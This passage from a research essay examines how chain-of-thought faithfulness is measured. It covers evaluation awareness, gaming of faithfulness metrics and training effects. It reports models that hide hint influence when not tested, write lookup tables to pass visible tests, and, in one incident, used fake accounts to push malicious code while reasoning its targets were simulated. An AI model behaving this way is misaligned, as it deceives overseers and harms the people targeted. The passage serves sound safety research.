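The evidence on sensitivity is especially weak. According to the study's limitations section, SIFT's sensitivity is 0.26 instead of 0.76, and two of the three altering changes had only three pairs each. A detector that responds correctly 37% of the time would get all three pairs right about one time in twenty. Invariance results are hard to interpret without a reliable figure for sensitivity, because an unresponsive detector would also look stable.

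The study also reports using hidden states from Claude 3 and GPT-4o, but states elsewhere that such models don't make them available. Its two requirements and its advice to average several runs are still useful. Its figures need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

### Mechanisms that respond identically

A metric that uses only the model's responses to a set of interventions has a limit, even if it passes every stress test. Mohammad and colleagues prove that it must give the same score to any two mechanisms that respond identically to all of these interventions. This follows directly from the definition, so the important question is whether such mechanisms exist.

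The koala example suggests that corruption tests could miss the difference between a faithful and an unfaithful explanation. Two models both write that koalas are marsupials, but only model A internally uses this fact to reach "No". Model B has memorised the answer, so its explanation is unfaithful. Both keep answering "No" with probability 0.98 when researchers cut the sentence short, add a mistake or replace it with dots, so every corruption test gives them the same low score.

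Researchers might distinguish the models with another intervention, such as telling both to assume that koalas are not marsupials. If A's probability of "No" fell to 0.70 and B's stayed at 0.98, that would be evidence that only A relied on the fact. The limit therefore applies to a particular set of interventions. Adding more can reveal more differences between mechanisms, but some differences could remain hidden however many interventions researchers use.

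Internal access can also help. Mohammad and colleagues point out that if some internal measurement differs between the two mechanisms, a detector can use it to tell them apart. But the difference alone doesn't show which mechanism matches the explanation. If researchers found a "marsupial" feature that is active in A and not in B, they would still have to suppress it and check that A's answer changes, because a model can represent a fact without using it.

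### Is self-consistency enough?

The same problem underlies Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that existing tests measure only self-consistency. They add that a model could use separate parameters for its answers and explanations and still have them agree, or use the same parameters for both and contradict itself. They conclude that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

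Parcalabescu and Frank are right that consistency isn't sufficient for faithfulness. Whether it is necessary depends on the test. Model A's explanation, for example, is accurate but fails the corruption tests. Parcalabescu and Frank also hold that an explanation is faithful only if the input tokens contribute similarly to it and to the answer, which is what CC-SHAP measures. But a model might choose its answer from one word and need the rest of the question to write a grammatical sentence about that word. The contributions would then differ even if the sentence were true. Failing a consistency test is therefore only evidence of unfaithfulness, and researchers need planted causes to measure how strong that evidence is.

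Parcalabescu and Frank also doubt that looking inside the model would settle the matter, because it is unclear how much the parameters behind an answer and its explanation may differ before the explanation counts as unfaithful. One way around this is to test the explanation's claims instead. "No, because koalas are marsupials" implies that the fact about marsupials helped produce the answer, and researchers can test that by changing the fact, whether or not the same parameters produced the answer and the explanation. Vague explanations are harder to test, since "I considered the evidence carefully" implies almost nothing about what would change the answer.

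### Do test results carry over to real use?

Faithfulness may also change when a model moves from testing to real use. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

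Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, can undermine all such tests. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for it in an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

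A model's ability to recognise tests could have a large effect on its faithfulness score. Suppose a model acknowledges 90% of the hints that sway it when it thinks it is being tested, but only 40% otherwise. If it recognises 80% of the test cases, the measured rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. If it mistakes only 5% of ordinary conversations for tests, the rate in real use is 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 40% = 42.5%. The metric could therefore judge every CoT correctly and still overstate how faithful the model is in real use.

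The metric could also become less accurate. A model might openly discuss a hint that looks planted but use one in an ordinary-looking email without mentioning it, and a classifier validated on the first kind of case may miss the second. Hint tests are especially prone to this problem because an answer in a tag next to the question looks artificial.

A similar ambiguity has already caused a dispute about safety tests. In a UK AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to try to get harmful code past an outside developer. Anthropic and the institute also tested other models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

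A CoT's mention of a test is itself a self-report that may be unfaithful, so sorting cases by it may misclassify some of them. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

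A better test would run each question in four versions, with and without a hint, and with and without details that suggest the model is being tested. Repeated runs would show how much the hint affects the answer in each setting. Researchers could then compare how often the model acknowledges the hints that sway it, and have people check the classifier's verdicts separately in both settings. These comparisons would show whether removing the signs of a test makes the model less open about hints, makes the metric less accurate, or both. The model may still recognise a test from details nobody thought to remove, so finding no difference would be weaker evidence than finding one.

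## What happens when a model is trained to score well

A faithfulness metric that passes its validation study can still fail once developers train a model to score well on it. The study shows only that scores track faithfulness for the explanations it tested, while training favours whatever raises the score, including explanations unlike any in the study. This is a case of Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control, and that Strathern later generalized the point to any measure that becomes a target.

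A higher score after training can therefore have several causes. Suppose hints change a model's answers to 100 questions, and its CoT mentions this for 40 of them. After training, the rate is about 90%. The model may have learned to mention the influence of hints where it used to leave it out, which is what the developers wanted. Or it may have stopped following those hints. If it now ignores 56 of the 60 hints it used to follow without mentioning their influence, the rate becomes 40 out of 44, or 91%, with no change in how it explains its answers. It may also have learned a stock phrase, such as "I have considered the professor's suggestion", which the classifier accepts whether or not the suggestion affected the answer. Ignoring misleading hints is good, but only the first change makes the explanations more faithful.

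### Better deletion scores from the same attributions

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without improving the attributions. They exploited the fact that a text with words missing is easy to tell from a whole one. They trained a classifier to recognise which kind of input it had received, and wrapped it around the original model:

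- **Whole text:** the original model answers as usual.
- **Only the top-ranked words:** the wrapper sets the probability of the model's original answer to 1.
- **Text without the top-ranked words:** the wrapper sets that probability to 0.

For example, a model might assign "I like this movie. The acting is great" a 0.7 probability of being positive, which falls to 0.4 when the top-ranked words are removed, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper replaces the 0.4 with 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the highest value possible for this text.

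The table shows the results for film reviews, with the top 10% of tokens as the explanation. Higher is better for comprehensiveness and lower is better for sufficiency.

| Attribution | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
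| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

The model's predictions on whole reviews stayed the same, with an F1 of 92.4%. Yet random attributions on the wrapped model scored better than every real attribution on the original one in both columns. (The paper lists identical figures for random attributions on a second dataset, so one of the two sets may be a copying error.) Sufficiency changed less because the original model was already confident when given only the top-ranked words, which left little room for improvement.

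Ordinary training could unintentionally have an effect similar to this wrapper's. If developers reward a model for high comprehensiveness, it can score well by lowering its confidence whenever words are missing, without any change to the attributions.

Training the scoring model on damaged inputs doesn't solve the problem. EVAL-X, another metric that Hsia and colleagues tested, uses a separate model trained on texts with random words hidden. It gives this model only the highlighted words and checks whether it can predict the label. This is meant to catch explanations that merely encode the answer, for instance by highlighting a full stop in positive reviews and a comma in negative ones. EVAL-X flags the explanations if the separate model's accuracy is more than 10% below that of the model being explained, which was 92.5% here.

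Hsia and colleagues scored well on EVAL-X by highlighting the words most typical of the predicted class in the training data. These explanations used the model's answer but no other information about the model. EVAL-X's accuracy was 83.7% with 10 highlighted words and 92.4% with 100. Someone who can query EVAL-X needs only one word, because they can search the text for any word that makes it predict the desired label.

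Hsia and colleagues think benchmarks are meant for optimizing a metric, but they object that researchers can raise these scores without making the progress the scores are supposed to measure.

### Repairing the counterfactual mention test

Researchers have repaired the counterfactual mention test several times since Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. An explanation fails the test if it doesn't mention an inserted word that changed the model's answer. In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit, and the model labels the hypothesis "A tall person in a suit" neutral. When the test inserts "blue" before "suit", the label changes to contradiction, but the model explains that a man is not a tall person.

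Atanasova and colleagues inserted random words and words chosen by a model trained to find influential insertions. In one dataset, they found an insertion that changed the answer without being mentioned for up to 59% of the texts. They warn that this is not an overall rate of unfaithfulness. The figure also depends on how hard the researchers search. If each inserted word had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer without being mentioned, trying 16 words per text would find at least one such word for about 56% of texts.

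*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out that the test is easy to game. A model that repeats the whole input as its explanation never fails, because it always mentions the inserted word. Models can benefit from this weakness without being trained on the metric. The table shows results for Llama 2-70B on three datasets, with explanations written after the answer.

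| Dataset | Influential words left unmentioned | Correlation between influence and mention |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA (common-sense questions) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE (which sentence defies common sense?) | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The explanations for ECQA are the most faithful by the original test. But they tend to be long and repeat much of the question, so they mention nearly as many words that made no difference to the answer as words that did. A mention is therefore weak evidence that a word influenced the answer.

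Siegel and colleagues repaired the test by correlating influence with mention, as in the last column. They measure influence as half the sum of the absolute changes in the answers' probabilities. This fixes another flaw in the original test, which counts a change from 49% to 51% as influential if it switches the answer, but not a change from 1% to 49%.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, simplified the repair for models whose probabilities aren't available. Their version, phi-CCT, uses only whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the word. Across their experiments, it accounted for 92% of the variation in the earlier correlation, compared with 9% for the original test.

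Suppose researchers insert 1,000 words, one at a time, and 100 of them change the answer:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | 90 | 10 |
| Made no difference | 90 | 810 |

The phi correlation is

φ = (90 × 810 − 90 × 10) / √(180 × 820 × 100 × 900) ≈ 0.62

This model would score 90% on the original test, and a model that mentioned all 1,000 words would score 100%. φ is undefined for the second model because the numerator and denominator are both 0. If that model left out a few words at random, its expected φ would be about 0.

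Siegel and colleagues turn this into a formal test of metrics. They call a metric α-gameable if some model can score α even though what it mentions is statistically independent of what influenced it. The original test is 1-gameable, so such a model can get a perfect score. They prove that phi-CCT is at most 0-gameable.

But φ also depends on how many of the inserted words are influential. If 500 of the 1,000 words changed the answer and the model still mentioned 90% of these and 10% of the others, φ would be 0.80 instead of 0.62. Two studies could therefore get different scores for the same behaviour. Siegel and colleagues propose F-AUROC to avoid this. They prompt the model for explanations of different lengths, plot the share of influential words it mentions against the share of other words it mentions, and calculate the area under the outline of these points. With one prompt and the mention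 rates above, F-AUROC is 0.90 whether φ is 0.62 or 0.80. A model whose mentions are unrelated to influence should get 0.5, though its measured score will tend to be slightly higher because the method ignores prompts that do worse than chance.

All these versions check only whether the inserted word appears in the explanation, so "the word 'blue' made no difference" counts as a mention. The proofs don't address this weakness. Siegel and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that an illogical explanation can score well if it contains the right words.

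### Training on the repaired metric

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with a reward based on phi-CCT. An explanation earns 1 if it mentions inserted text that changed the answer or omits inserted text that didn't, and 0 otherwise. The inserted text was either a single random word or a statement of opinion such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

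They balanced the data so that half of the insertions changed the answer. In the worked example, where the data is unbalanced, the model behaves correctly on 90 + 810 = 900 of the 1,000 words, so its average reward is 0.9. A model that never mentioned any inserted word would also get 0.9, because 900 of the words made no difference. With balanced data and the same mention rates, the first model would still get 0.9, but the silent one would get only 0.5.

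The table shows phi-CCT before and after training, on test questions from the two datasets used in training and on two other datasets.

| Inserted text | Model | Same datasets | New datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
| Random word | Qwen | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |
| Opinion | Llama | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
| Opinion | Qwen | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |

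Training on opinions carried over to new datasets, especially for Qwen, but training on random words barely did. Llama's score of 0.070 has a margin of error of 0.071, and Qwen's gain is well within the margin. Training on opinions could carry over better because the opinions follow a few fixed templates, which makes them easy to recognise in any dataset.

Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was also weak. Cheah and colleagues highlight one exception, a score of 0.178 for Llama. They write that this model was trained on random words and tested on opinions, and they suggest that it may have learned a general rule about disclosing influences. But their results table lists that score under training on opinions and testing on random words. For the direction they describe, the table lists only 0.057.

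The gains could also overstate how faithful the explanations became. Cheah and colleagues used the original model to label which insertions changed the answer, and kept these labels throughout training. A teacher's opinion that swayed the original model may no longer sway the trained one. They warn that part of the gain may come from the model's decisions drifting towards the old labels. They also write in one passage that the evaluation used the trained model's current decisions, but in the limitations section that it used the original model's. If the limitations section is right, the scores measure how well the trained model's explanations describe the original model's decisions.

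Some rewarded explanations are plainly bad. In one question, Remy is in a hurry while giving directions, and the model must say what Remy will want to do next. Inserting the word "tutorially" into one option made the model switch to another, making sure the directions were accurate. A trained model explained this choice by saying that Remy would carry on "without worrying about making sure they are accurate". This explanation contradicted the answer but earned the full reward because it also contained "tutorially".

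In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues fine-tuned the models to predict, yes or no, whether an insertion had changed their answer. For random words, the correlation between Qwen's predictions and the truth reached 0.552 on the same datasets but only 0.115 on new ones. The fine-tuned models still often wrote in their explanations that the word had no effect, so being able to detect an influence didn't lead them to disclose it.

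Cheah and colleagues checked for some forms of gaming. The reward made explanations shorter, especially when the model treated the insertion as unimportant, but it didn't make the model copy more of the prompt. They found some transfer to new tasks, but they didn't test the trained models on any other established faithfulness metric, so their study can't show whether scores on other metrics would improve too.

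### Changing how the model learns

Developers can also try to make CoTs more faithful without rewarding a faithfulness score. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* takes this approach, after first checking its metrics on two models. Four language-model judges had found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hints that changed its answer in 89.4% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. As mentioned earlier, the metric that removes the CoT ranked these models the wrong way round. The study relied mainly on three metrics that got the order right:

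- **Answer uncertainty:** how unsure a separate model is about the answer after reading only the CoT.
- **Prompt share:** the share of the answer's sensitivity, measured by gradients, that falls on the prompt.
- **CoT share:** the share that falls on the CoT.

This is a weak validation, because a metric unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking two models correctly. The last two metrics are also closely linked, since a larger share for the CoT usually means a smaller one for the prompt. Both may also depend on the CoT's length. If every token had equal influence and the prompt had 100 tokens, lengthening the CoT from 300 tokens to 900 would raise its share from 75% to 90%, ignoring the answer's own tokens.

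The study then trained models with reinforcement learning, using an ordinary reward for correct answers or working code. Its most consistent method changes only how the model learns from that reward, by letting only the CoT tokens, not the prompt or answer tokens, directly update the weights. The metric scores are not part of the reward, so the model has less incentive to exploit them. But the method is meant to strengthen the route from the CoT to the answer, which the CoT share also measures, so some improvement on that metric is expected.

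In one task, models were rewarded for repairing faulty code so that it passed a set of visible tests. With every training method, they learned to cheat by writing a lookup table of the tests' answers, and they passed nearly all the visible tests but only about a third of the hidden ones. The CoT almost never revealed the lookup table after standard training, but it usually did after training through the CoT. The main measure counts the cheating as revealed if lookup code appears in the CoT, so the models may just have learned to draft their code there. A monitor could still spot the cheating, and a language-model judge also classified most of the CoTs as revealing it.

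In a stronger test, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on maths problems without hints and then given wrong hints on 1,000 new problems. The model was about equally likely to follow the hints after standard training and after training through the CoT. When it did follow them, the share of CoTs that explicitly acknowledged the hint fell over the course of standard training but stayed stable with training through the CoT. Hint acknowledgment was not part of the training, so this is some evidence of transfer to a new metric and a new situation. But the method seems to have prevented a decline in explicit acknowledgment, not increased it.

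The study also reports that the rate of implicit acknowledgment reached about 0.9. This figure is less convincing if an implicit acknowledgment only requires the hinted number to appear in the CoT, as it does in the study's arithmetic task. A model that follows the hint gives that number as its answer, so almost any CoT that states its answer would qualify.

### The case for training on consistency

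Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should go further and train language models for self-consistency in general. Standard training scores each response separately, but some failures only appear when we compare responses. For example, a model that agrees with whichever view the user expresses may give a reasonable answer in every conversation. They propose scoring groups of inputs and outputs for consistency and adding that score to the usual training objective.

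For a CoT, the function would test the description of how the model reached its answer. If the CoT describes a factor as decisive, the developer changes that factor in the prompt and runs the model again. The CoT counts as faithful if the new answer is the one its reasoning implies. Suppose a model rejects a job applicant and its CoT gives a lack of programming experience as the reason. If adding programming experience to the application doesn't change the decision, the stated reason looks wrong.

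This approach has the advantage that many consistency checks need no correct answers from outside the model. Pres and colleagues also argue that recognising an inconsistency is easier than writing the right response to every input, and that language models can do much of the checking. They hope that training on many kinds of consistency will generalize to others, much as training on some instructions teaches a model to follow new ones. They would accept some loss of accuracy for a model whose explanations are reliable, because users in high-stakes settings could then audit it.

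They also discuss the objection that a model might avoid contradictions by giving cautious answers that commit it to very little, and suggest combining consistency with rewards for helpfulness or limiting how far training can move the model. They acknowledge that persuasive explanations may mislead the people who judge consistency, and that consistent behaviour doesn't guarantee honesty. Strong pressure for consistency might even give a model a stable picture of itself, which could help it anticipate oversight. They reply that deception becomes harder to sustain when the checks cover many situations, and that a model trained to explain itself might report its intentions. This reply depends on the checks covering the situations where the model has a reason to deceive.

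Inconsistency is worth reducing even if, as Parcalabescu and Frank argue, consistency isn't enough for faithfulness. But a consistency score can rise because the explanation changes to match the behaviour, or because the behaviour changes to match the explanation. Suppose the hiring model uses gender in its decisions, contrary to its explanations. Training could correct the explanations or stop the model from using gender. Developers would probably prefer the second result, but it wouldn't show that the model had become any better at explaining itself. Pres and colleagues treat the two changes as separate training goals, and a study of faithfulness should report them separately too.

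### Testing again after training

Training pressure on a model's visible reasoning can also teach the model to conceal what it is doing. Developers who train on a faithfulness metric, or on anything close to one, therefore need evidence of faithfulness that they didn't train on.

#### Metrics left out of training

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, suggested an early version of this safeguard, which is to train a model on one kind of explanation and see whether other kinds improve. They asked models for several kinds, each with its own check. In one, the model edits a text so that it would give the opposite answer. In another, it blanks out the words it needs, so that it can no longer answer. A fresh session then tests whether the edit had the intended effect. Training on one kind may not improve the others, because in their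 results the most faithful kind varied with the model and the task.

The metric held out of training should work differently from the one used in training. Hsia and colleagues' wrapper targeted comprehensiveness and sufficiency together, so good scores on both would have been weak evidence of faithfulness. A model can pass a check on the words it blanks out by blanking out the whole text. For a model trained on phi-CCT, a better choice might be to ask it about preferences with known weights. The held-out metric also has to stay out of the reward, unlike in the uncertainty training described earlier, where agreement between samples served as both reward and evaluation.

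Developers also shouldn't use this metric to choose between training runs. If 20 runs are equally good and each score has a standard error of 0.03, the highest score will be about 0.06 above the average by luck alone. The more often developers choose runs this way, the more they optimize for this metric too.

#### New planted causes

Labels for cases planted before training may no longer be right, as Cheah and colleagues' frozen labels show. Developers should therefore rerun the trained model with and without each hint. They should also report how often hints swayed the model before and after training, so that readers can tell whether it became more open about hints or just less likely to follow them.

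Some of the causes should also be of kinds that weren't in the training data. If the model was trained on opinions from teachers and friends, the test could use a leaked answer key or a note in a tool's output. Researchers can plant a cause with a hint in the prompt, which leaves the trained model unchanged. They can also plant one by fine-tuning, but this changes the model and might undo the effect they want to measure.

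#### Revalidating the metric

The metric needs a new validation study after training because training can change its error rate. Suppose a hint sways a model's answers, and 40% of the CoTs acknowledge the hint's influence. Before training, a classifier recognises 90% of these acknowledgements and wrongly accepts 5% of the other CoTs, so the measured rate is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 5% = 39%. Training then teaches the model to write that it considered the hint but reached its answer independently. If the classifier now wrongly accepts 60% of the CoTs that don't acknowledge the hint's influence, the measured rate rises to 72%, even though the true rate is still 40%. People could detect this by labelling a new sample of CoTs from the trained model.

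Training can make a metric unreliable even when nobody is optimizing for it. One metric in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* compares the probabilities of the answer with and without direct access to the prompt. After training on code repair, the model often gave its answers probabilities close to 1, and the metric's value depended heavily on the little uncertainty that remained. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* found the gradient-based metrics more stable, but stability isn't evidence that they still track faithfulness. To show that they do, researchers would have to repeat the test against known cases on the trained model.
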